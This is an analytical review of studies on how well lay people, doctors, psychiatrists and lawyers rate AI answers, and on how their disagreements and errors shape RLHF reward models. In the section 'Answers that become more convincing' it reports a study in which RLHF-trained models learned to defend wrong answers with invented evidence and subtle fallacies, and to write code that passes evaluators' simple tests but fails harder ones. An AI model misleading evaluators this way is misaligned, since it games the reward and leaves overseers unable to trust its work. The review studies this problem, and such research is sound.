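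In one of the study's sample questions, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is that the surgery may help but that this "is not guaranteed". That answer sounds measured, and a reader who did not already know the cause would see nothing in it to suggest a mistake.

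"Low accuracy" was a fairly mild label, since an answer could receive it when three of the four physicians marked the answer "maybe". The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. Current models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3 did, so the study is better evidence of how readers judge medical answers than of how accurate today's answers are.

The closest evidence for law comes from *Objection Overruled!* by Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024). They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a UK legal advice forum, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer. Lay participants in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

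| Experiment | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for the model was small but appeared both times the source was hidden. When participants knew the source, the difference was not significant. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) and scored as harder to read, so neither length nor plain language explains the preference. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, and also cite the confident tone of AI advice.

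These ratings do not measure legal accuracy, which the researchers did not assess. In one question, a homeowner reported that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The model treated the refusal as valid and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader could feel confident about following the model's advice and give up a fence that the law allows.

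Accurate advice can even make readers less willing to act. A tenant asked about a landlord who had agreed to a dog and then produced a "no pets" clause, and the lawyer explained that the tenant's best argument would be hard to make. If the lawyer was right, good advice should leave the tenant less willing to act, and a developer who trained a model on ratings of willingness to act would be penalising honest doubt. The experiments show that lay readers' confidence would be a poor measure of the advice's quality, though they do not show that the model's advice was worse overall.

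### How far users and doctors disagree

Both studies asked lay people about one answer at a time. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and expert choices between pairs of answers, the kind of preference labels that developers use in training. It drew 7,034 medical questions from public datasets, including records from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For each question, a user had already picked the answer they preferred, and three physicians then relabelled every pair.

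The physicians matched the users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. Since two people choosing at random between two answers would match half the time, this looks like a serious indictment of lay raters. But the physicians did not agree with one another all that often either. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees, so the average agreement between any two of them was

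$$0.552 + \frac{1}{3}(0.448) \approx 0.70$$

A user therefore matched a physician 6 to 10 percentage points less often than another physician would have. That gap is real, but much smaller than the 36 to 40 points by which users fell short of a perfect match. (Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 among the physicians. On an evenly balanced choice between two answers, 70% agreement would give 0.40, so the physicians may have had a third option, such as a tie.)

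Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. That may be right, but careless users could produce the same numbers. Suppose users judged exactly as physicians do on 60% of the questions and flipped a coin on the other 40%. They would match a physician about 62% of the time, in the middle of the observed range, without any systematic error. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the answers that users wrongly preferred had something in common, such as being more reassuring.

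The average also covers tasks with very different stakes, from emergency triage to insurance paperwork and editing medical text. A user may judge an edited paragraph as well as a physician does but be much worse at judging an answer about combining warfarin and ibuprofen, and a single match rate would hide the difference.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, added an AI model as a third kind of rater. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and collected answers from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Ten dietitians chose the better answer to each dietetics question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten lay users and GPT-4 also chose the better answer to each question.

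| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the AI judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the AI judge, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the AI judge | 80% | 80% |

The AI judge agreed with lay users more often than with experts, and telling it to act as an expert closed only part of the gap. The study does not directly report how often lay users and experts agreed with each other. It is also small, and the difference between 80% and 64% is four questions out of 25.

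The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. A dietitian rejected an answer because it misleadingly blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The AI judge often missed such problems and repeated details from the answer it preferred. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could absorb.

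Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favored the same answers as lay users because its developer had trained it on lay users' preferences. The experiment did not test this, and GPT-4 and the lay users could have responded to the same surface features. Either way, a developer who checks an AI judge against lay raters may see 80% agreement and conclude that the judge works, when both miss the same errors.

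### Answers that become more convincing

A lay rater's error rate can change as a model is trained, because training changes the answers the rater judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people spotted wrong answers before and after a model was trained on human approval. They had small models from 2023 answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and write short programs. Both tasks had known solutions.

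For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through a freelance marketplace, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw the passage, the question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to try. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to check each program.

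Training the model raised the share of its answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People also became worse at catching mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they approved 41% of the wrong answers before this training and 65% afterwards, and their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. With an error rate above 50%, adding evaluators would make a majority vote less accurate if all the questions were equally hard.

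The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Nobody had instructed the trained model to mislead anyone, but it defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained a subtle fallacy. In the programming task, the students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

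The effect occurred even though the reward model behind the 65% figure had learned from evaluators with no time limit. The final evaluators were under time pressure, though, and neither task was medical or legal, so the size of the effect in those fields is unknown. Lay raters in those fields have a clear disadvantage compared with Wen and colleagues' readers, who had the source passage in front of them. Someone comparing two answers about a sore knee usually has only the answers.

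### Ratings without a settled view

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters have opinions at all, which is a separate problem from having wrong ones. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view, partly to be cooperative and partly to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In each example, one person scored an identical reply more than once.

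| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
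| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The researchers recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and redesign the task where preferences are constructed. For artefacts, they recommend making the task clearer or screening raters better. They recommend that developers make full use only of genuine preferences in training. Among 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, the researchers counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine preference. They chose these cases for their inconsistency and classified them by their own judgement, so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are in ordinary ratings.

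To find unstable judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater score the same item similarly on another occasion?
- Framing consistency: does the score survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact?
- Order consistency: does the choice stay the same when the two answers swap places?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value?

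A rater can pass all four and still be wrong, because the tests do not detect missing knowledge. A rater who does not know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin may prefer the ibuprofen answer every time.

Unstable judgement can produce systematic error as well as random error. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the framing test to Li, Mire and colleagues' *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 lay people scored how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. For two differently worded requests about how to reverse-engineer an app, about 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost identical, at 48 and 49, because the differences cancelled out. For two requests about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, about 24% of raters were similarly inconsistent, but the averages were 80 and 65. The wording had moved people in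 the same direction, so the error was systematic.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms* reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but the paper's appendix supports a smaller figure of 11.3%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, which gives the 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to combine these two counts, which add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%.

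Even that figure depends on which requests were chosen. Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline cases, and 64% of the requests come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Verdicts on such cases flip easily, so ordinary training data would probably show fewer reversals.

The filter also made the verdicts stricter. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the effect of filtering, but removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half the difference, or about 6.6 points. The shift still matters, because random error alone would not make one group systematically more lenient.

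The filter may also have removed some of the most discerning raters. It measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as harm to children, compared with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. But the requests within a theme ranged from mild to severe. A careful rater who gave a worried parent's question 10 and a predator's question 95 would vary widely within the theme, while someone who gave everything about children 90 would look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

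Li and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as information about people's values rather than something to clean up. They found that AI systems predicted harm scores better when they took account of who was rating. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower scores, and those who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. But such traits by themselves explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, while the content of the request explained 27%.

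How far this argument applies to medicine and law depends on the question. Reasonable people can disagree about how bluntly a chatbot should discuss a poor prognosis, and a developer who averages their views loses information about that disagreement. But whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin is a matter of fact, so if lay raters split evenly on it, the split reflects who knew the answer.

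### Errors that the rating task creates

Some of the instability comes from the rating format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computing course judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two formats. In one they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both answers and chose the better one, or neither.

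The same person's preferences matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. Two different people using the side-by-side format agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing the rater. In most mismatches, a rater preferred one answer in one format and had no preference in the other. Outright reversals made up about 12% of cases. Raters mostly disagreed about different answers in each format, which suggests that much of the ambiguity came from the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data than separate scores.

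The researchers had told raters to judge "quality" without defining it, and many real projects use criteria almost as vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A patient with a new diagnosis might receive one answer that explains the disease and another that offers comfort. Two raters who prefer different answers may share the same values but have interpreted the instruction differently.

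Tighter definitions can also cause problems. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount a project that classified television programmes by how violent they were. To get raters to agree, the researchers wrote rules so strict that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions to limit fatigue, and a pilot study to find out why raters disagree. For concepts that people recognise but cannot define, they advise relying on raters' ordinary understanding.

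Forcing raters to pick a winner causes a different problem. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's side-by-side format, raters expressed no preference in 20% of their judgements, but many training sets are collected without that option. Random picks mostly make it harder for the reward model to learn which answer is better, whereas if raters all break ties the same way, the model learns a preference they don't have.

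Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs in which one answer is longer, and length has nothing to do with quality. In 800 pairs they have a real preference, and they prefer the longer answer half the time. In the other 200 they can't decide, so they choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The longer answer therefore wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives longer answers a reward that is higher by log(600/400), or about 0.4 points, even though no rater judged an answer to be better because it was long.

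Forced choice can also lead raters who lack the relevant knowledge to give unstable judgements. A lay rater who does not know which of two drug doses is correct would say so if the form allowed it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. In a medical or legal project, a high rate of "cannot judge" answers would also help the developer see which questions need a doctor or a lawyer.

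### What lay raters judge well

Kraus and Kroll make the best case for lay raters. They argue that when a system's users have to agree with its decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' judgements. Their examples include detecting abusive language and picking out the main points of a meeting. The argument also applies to parts of medical and legal advice. A patient knows best whether they could follow an explanation, and a tenant knows better than a lawyer whether they would rather keep the flat or get the deposit back.

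Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5 and of the doctors' answers at just under 4. The lower rating was fair, since some of the doctors' replies contain typing errors and unexplained abbreviations. A physician who already knows what such a reply means is poorly placed to judge whether a patient would understand it.

But people can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it. Participants in the study by Schneiders and colleagues felt more willing to act on the advice that scored as harder to read. An answer can also be clear because it leaves out an important complication. "Take ibuprofen with food" is easier to follow than a warning about two interacting drugs. The person with the sore knee can say that they need pain relief, but they don't know that they need a warning about bleeding.

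A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking lay raters narrower questions. Raters could say whether they understood an answer and whether it dealt with their situation, instead of choosing the better answer. They could also say what they would do next, and a clinician could check whether the answer advised that. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend separate ratings for separate qualities.

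A user in Lyu and colleagues' data who chose an answer that all three physicians rejected may have missed a clinical error, or may have picked the only answer they could understand.

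## Disagreement and error among doctors and lawyers

Developers can replace lay raters with doctors and lawyers. A doctor, for example, is far more likely to know that ibuprofen and warfarin are a dangerous combination. Developers then tend to treat the expert's label as correct, which is safe only if experts mostly agree or if their differences cancel out when enough labels are combined. The three physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study were unanimous on only 55% of the pairs they judged. How much this disagreement matters for training depends on its cause.

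### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 answers that four AI models wrote to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in severity and bluntness. For example, one heavy drinker admits to drinking far more than before, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate.

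Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm. They had a written description of what each score meant, practised together for 90 minutes beforehand, and did not know which model had written each answer.

The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight qualities they scored. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally call anything under 0.40 poor. The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits and recommended professional help. With all the qualities pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

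Disagreement was also greater on the more dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured it by the average distance of the three scores from their mean. The average was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, although disagreement was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but not large. The typical disagreement about suicide was between that of scores of 4, 4 and 5, which have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5, which have one of 0.67.

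Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and scored it fairly generously if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer counted as a failure. Psychiatrist C worried about how little an AI knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

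Few answers did, and C gave 92% of them a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which further training or discussion would not reconcile. The evidence is strong on boundaries, where the interviews explain the scores almost exactly, but weaker elsewhere. For example, C averaged over 4.7 on the two harm scales, where a 5 meant no foreseeable harm. C apparently saw the least harm, which does not fit the picture of C as the harshest judge throughout, yet the paper cites these scores as a sign that C saw the most. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so the study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from stable views and how much from passing ones.

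The agreement statistics are low partly because most of the answers were similar in quality. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, and when answers vary this little, even small differences between raters make up a large share of the variation. *MedTutor* (2026), a paper on an AI system for teaching radiology, reports an extreme case in which three radiologists' scores for one set of AI-written teaching material had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.228, although 94% of the scores were within one point of each other.

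A difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Suppose one psychiatrist gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They differ on every answer, but two scores drawn at random from all their scores would differ only about half the time. Alpha is therefore close to −1, even though the psychiatrists never rank two answers in opposite orders.

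This matters for training because a constant gap in strictness between raters disappears when they compare two answers instead of scoring each one. But comparisons would not have made C's judgments about boundaries very informative, because a rater who thinks 92% of answers fail in the same way can seldom say which of two is better in that respect.

### Yes-or-no judgements from 186 physicians

A much larger body of expert judgements comes from HealthBench, a test of medical AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each one, a physician read a conversation, an AI's answer and one written criterion, and recorded whether the answer met the criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had exactly two raters.

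Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. The individual physician accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Hardly any physicians were generally strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The question's medical specialty also made little difference.

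The unexplained 81.8% is not all disagreement. It also includes variation that the physicians agreed about, because one answer met a criterion and another did not. A rough calculation can separate the two. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians voting at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). They actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives

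$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

On this estimate, a little over 60% of the variation in the labels came from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Agreement was therefore somewhat better than among the psychiatrists, but still weak. Comparing the two papers directly may give the opposite impression, because Borgohain and Mariathas report a "physician ICC" of 2.4%. A low value is good for their figure, which is the share of variation due to the rater, but bad for Jafari and colleagues' ICC, which is the share due to the answers.

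Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had already classified some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

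Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The criteria concern what the answer did, so two physicians who are both unsure whether a treatment works can still agree that the answer admitted the uncertainty. If the patient's age and medicines are missing, however, each physician has to imagine a patient. Psychiatrist B described the same problem in the other study: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

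The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The comparison between kinds of uncertainty also did not adjust for the criteria that physicians applied to each group of conversations, and some criteria are harder to judge. For example, physicians disagreed about whether an answer sought enough context in 30% of cases, but about whether it expressed the right degree of uncertainty in only 19% of cases.

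### Why only one study found strong personal leanings

The rating format probably explains much of the difference. On a five-point scale, each rater decides how good an answer has to be to deserve a 4, whereas a yes-or-no criterion leaves less to the rater's judgment.

The boundaries scale also combined two requirements. To earn a 4, an answer had to state the AI's role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. C insisted on the statement, while A seems to have accepted the recommendation alone. If the researchers had asked about each requirement separately, A and C might have agreed about what almost every answer contained. Whoever chose the criteria, rather than A and C, would then have decided whether a reminder is necessary.

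*CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers, offers some support for simpler formats. The researchers found that letting experts "partially agree" with a statement added variability but no value, so they merged those ratings with full agreement. But simple categories don't guarantee agreement. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts categorised the output of systems that look up medical sources before answering. Agreement (alpha) was 0.926 for judgements about the evidence a model had selected, but only 0.512 for whether its statements were factual. The researchers suggest that clinicians' background knowledge and experience affected their judgements of factuality.

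With only three psychiatrists, one person with an unusual standard can dominate the results, and C accounted for most of the gap on boundaries. Among 186 physicians, a few people like C would have little effect on the results. Three raters are also too few to show whether C's standard is rare or common among psychiatrists.

The 2.4% figure measures how strict each physician was on average across all the criteria, so it also misses some leanings. A physician who is strict about disclaimers but lenient about everything else could have an average close to normal. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for a separate leaning by each physician on each criterion, the share of variation attributed to the criterion fell by half. This suggests that such leanings account for about 8% of the variation, more than three times as much as general strictness. The effect of a clinical philosophy that matters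 only in certain kinds of case would still be part of the unexplained variation.

Psychiatry may also produce more disagreement than other fields. In trials of the diagnostic manual DSM-5, agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, according to a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas. HealthBench consists largely of family, internal and emergency medicine.

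HealthBench is better evidence of how common general strictness is among physicians, because so many physicians took part. The psychiatrist study better shows what can happen when a small expert panel works with an open-ended standard. Many medical AI projects are more like the psychiatrist study, since psychiatrists are expensive.

### How far lawyers agree

Nobody has studied lawyers' ratings of a chatbot's advice to clients in comparable depth. The best figures on agreement come from compliance documents and law exams.

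In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers to judge whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU AI Act. An AI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation, and three of the six raters scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied with one article of the Act. Agreement among the raters (alpha) was 0.651, just below the usual minimum of 0.67 for reliable data.

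One rater scored about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. Alpha rose to 0.786 without them, but Marino and colleagues kept both raters' scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. This was sensible, because removing the raters who differ most from the others usually raises alpha whether or not they were wrong.

A strict rater and a lenient rater offset each other only if both score the same excerpt. When three of six raters score each excerpt, an excerpt could easily get the strict rater without the lenient one. A developer can instead estimate how strict or lenient each rater is on average and adjust their scores by that amount, as long as the raters have seen similar material.

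That correction would not resolve the most disputed excerpt, which described risk management for a credit-scoring system and received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues point out that no court had yet interpreted the Act, so the raters had no ruling to guide them. Most of their analyses used the median of the three scores, which for this excerpt is 5 and does not reflect the score of 1.

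Lawyers also differ when they mark exams. In *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), three experts with Swiss law degrees independently scored 50 law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49, and two experts' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Unlike correlation, kappa is lower when some markers are stricter than others, so the gap between the two suggests that the experts ranked the answers fairly similarly but had different standards for a good mark.

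Fan and colleagues also tested a panel of three AI judges by comparing its score for each answer with the average score from two of the experts. The panel came closer to that average than the remaining expert did on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert they left out. This shows how much one lawyer's score can differ from other lawyers' scores. The panel was not necessarily more accurate, though, because even a panel that matched the average perfectly would repeat any mistake the experts shared.

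### Lawyers' bias against text labelled as AI-written

Experts can share a bias unrelated to the substance of an answer. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, gave 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia two short acknowledgements of debt, one longer than the other. People had written both, but the researchers labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and swapped the labels for half the participants.

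| Average score out of 5 | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all participants | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Correctness, lawyers only | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Language quality, all participants | 4.55 | 3.97 |

The effect looked smaller among lawyers than among students, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants' scores for correctness differed, 35 favoured the document with the human label and seven favoured the one with the AI label.

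In their comments, participants criticized the versions labelled as AI-written for matters such as wording, structure and missing detail, but nobody complained that either document failed to meet the legal requirements of the Czech Civil Code. One participant called the last paragraph "artificial" while conceding that it contained the same information as the human version. Harasta and colleagues suggest that the label has more influence on judgments that leave more room for personal preference.

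The lay participants in Schneiders and colleagues' study showed no such aversion to legal advice they knew came from GPT-4o. A developer who switches from lay raters to lawyers may therefore replace a mild preference for AI-written advice with a bias against it.

The effect of this bias on training depends on which answers the raters compare. If a lawyer knows that a model wrote both answers and marks both down equally, the preference label does not change. If a lawyer wrote one answer and a model the other, the bias could teach the reward model to favour whatever makes a text look human. Hiding the source from the raters would help, but hiring more lawyers would not, because they share the bias.

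### What averaging can fix

Some expert disagreement comes from careless mistakes and from borderline judgements that would have gone the other way on another day. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists assessed the same breast biopsies twice. For cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but not cancerous, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this kind of inconsistency could explain 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench, but no physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice.

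Averaging works well against slips because they are random errors. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), combining the votes of a panel of physicians settled whether most clinical answers were correct.

Averaging doctors' ratings doesn't supply information missing from the question. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee but does not list their other medicines. One doctor pictures a healthy 30-year-old and approves an answer that says yes. Another pictures a 75-year-old who may well be on warfarin and rejects the same answer. If the developer asks 100 doctors, the approval rate will mostly reflect which patients they imagined.

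Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling such gaps in the scenarios, which should make the doctors agree more. But real users leave things out, and in this scenario the best reply is probably to ask what else the user takes. Removing every incomplete question from the training data would also remove the examples from which a model could learn to ask.

Averaging can also misrepresent disagreements that come from different values or professional schools. When psychiatrist A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gave it a 2, the average was 3. The written scale defines a 3 as an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit that description. With preference labels, an even split between two schools trains the reward model to score both answers equally. Some other feature, such as length, may then determine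 which one the policy learns to write.

Adding raters makes such an average more stable without making it any more meaningful. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

With the pooled ICC of 0.269, the average rating of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone. Those 32 would give a reliable estimate of the average view among similar psychiatrists. If a third of them shared C's view, the average would reflect that proportion, and a developer who recruited from a different professional school would get a different but equally reliable number.

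Like lay raters, experts can also share an error. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, so psychiatrists could agree perfectly about which answers were safe for a suicidal user and still be wrong.

A developer cannot tell from a single label which of these problems caused it, and so has to test for them. If an expert scores the same answer differently a month later, the judgement was unstable. If two experts converge once they know the patient's age and medicines, they lacked information. If they still differ and can each explain why, as A and C could, they probably have different standards.

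### Evidence about a fact or authority over the model

When experts have different standards, the developer has to decide what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can play.

- **Extension.** The rater applies the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they used agreement with their own labels to help select raters.
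- **Evidence.** The rater's judgement is a reason to believe something, such as that a drug dose is correct or that most people would find a joke offensive.
- **Authority.** The rater has some right to decide how the model should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public.

These roles call for different procedures. A developer who wants evidence about a drug dose should choose raters who know about drugs, treat low agreement as a warning and, in most cases, follow the majority. Condorcet's theorem applies here because the question has a right answer. If the developer wants authoritative decisions instead, the raters should be chosen at random or to represent the population. The developer should then expect disagreement and keep the dissenters, because removing them would make the group less representative.

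Whether an answer has the right dose of bisoprolol is clearly a question of evidence. The dispute between psychiatrists A and C over whether an AI must remind people that it is not a professional is harder to classify. Jafari and colleagues call it an "irreducible normative conflict", but a trial could test parts of it by measuring whether reminders drive people away from help and whether users without them come to rely on the AI too much. The results might bring A and C closer to agreement.

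The psychiatrists would still have to decide how to weigh the harm of a person leaving the conversation against the harm of a person trusting it too much. Clinical training helps psychiatrists understand both harms, but it does not obviously give them the right to choose between the two on patients' behalf. Three psychiatrists don't represent the people who will use the product, and Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers may see the matter differently. The developer could consult a more representative group and accept its decision. Alternatively, the developer could make the decision and keep responsibility for it, and the psychiatrists would then be extending the developer's policy.

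Coyne warns against blurring this last distinction. A company might write the doctors' instructions itself, drop the doctors who disagreed with it, and then advertise that doctors shaped its medical model. The doctors would then appear partly responsible for any harm, although the company had made the important choices.

Courts have the authority to settle many legal disagreements, but their decisions often come too late for the training data. When Marino and colleagues' raters estimated the probability that a system complied with the AI Act, they were in effect predicting what a court would decide, so their scores are evidence of the likely ruling. A lawyer can also estimate the chance that the tenant with the dog and the "no pets" clause would win, but only the tenant can say whether that chance is worth the cost and worry of a dispute.

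Coyne recommends that developers split a judgement into separate questions, each with its own raters and its own method of combining their answers. He accepts that this costs more and doesn't settle how to weigh the results when they conflict. Most preference data can't be split this way, because the reward model receives the same label whatever the rater's reason. A doctor may prefer the cautious answer to the man who wants to stop his bisoprolol because stopping suddenly is dangerous, which is a medical fact. The doctor may also prefer it because they think a chatbot should never discuss stopping a prescribed medicine, which is a policy that many patients would reject.

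## How wrong labels change the reward model and the trained model

A reward model learns to reproduce raters' choices, including their mistakes. The harm depends mainly on how often raters get a particular question wrong. If they are wrong less than half the time, the model still learns to score the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin than it should, and once they are wrong more than half the time, it learns to score the worse answer higher.

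### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose that raters would prefer the paracetamol answer to the warfarin question with probability P if nobody made a slip, and that slips then reverse each label with probability ε. A label favours paracetamol if the rater preferred it and made no slip, or if the rater preferred ibuprofen and clicked the wrong button. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

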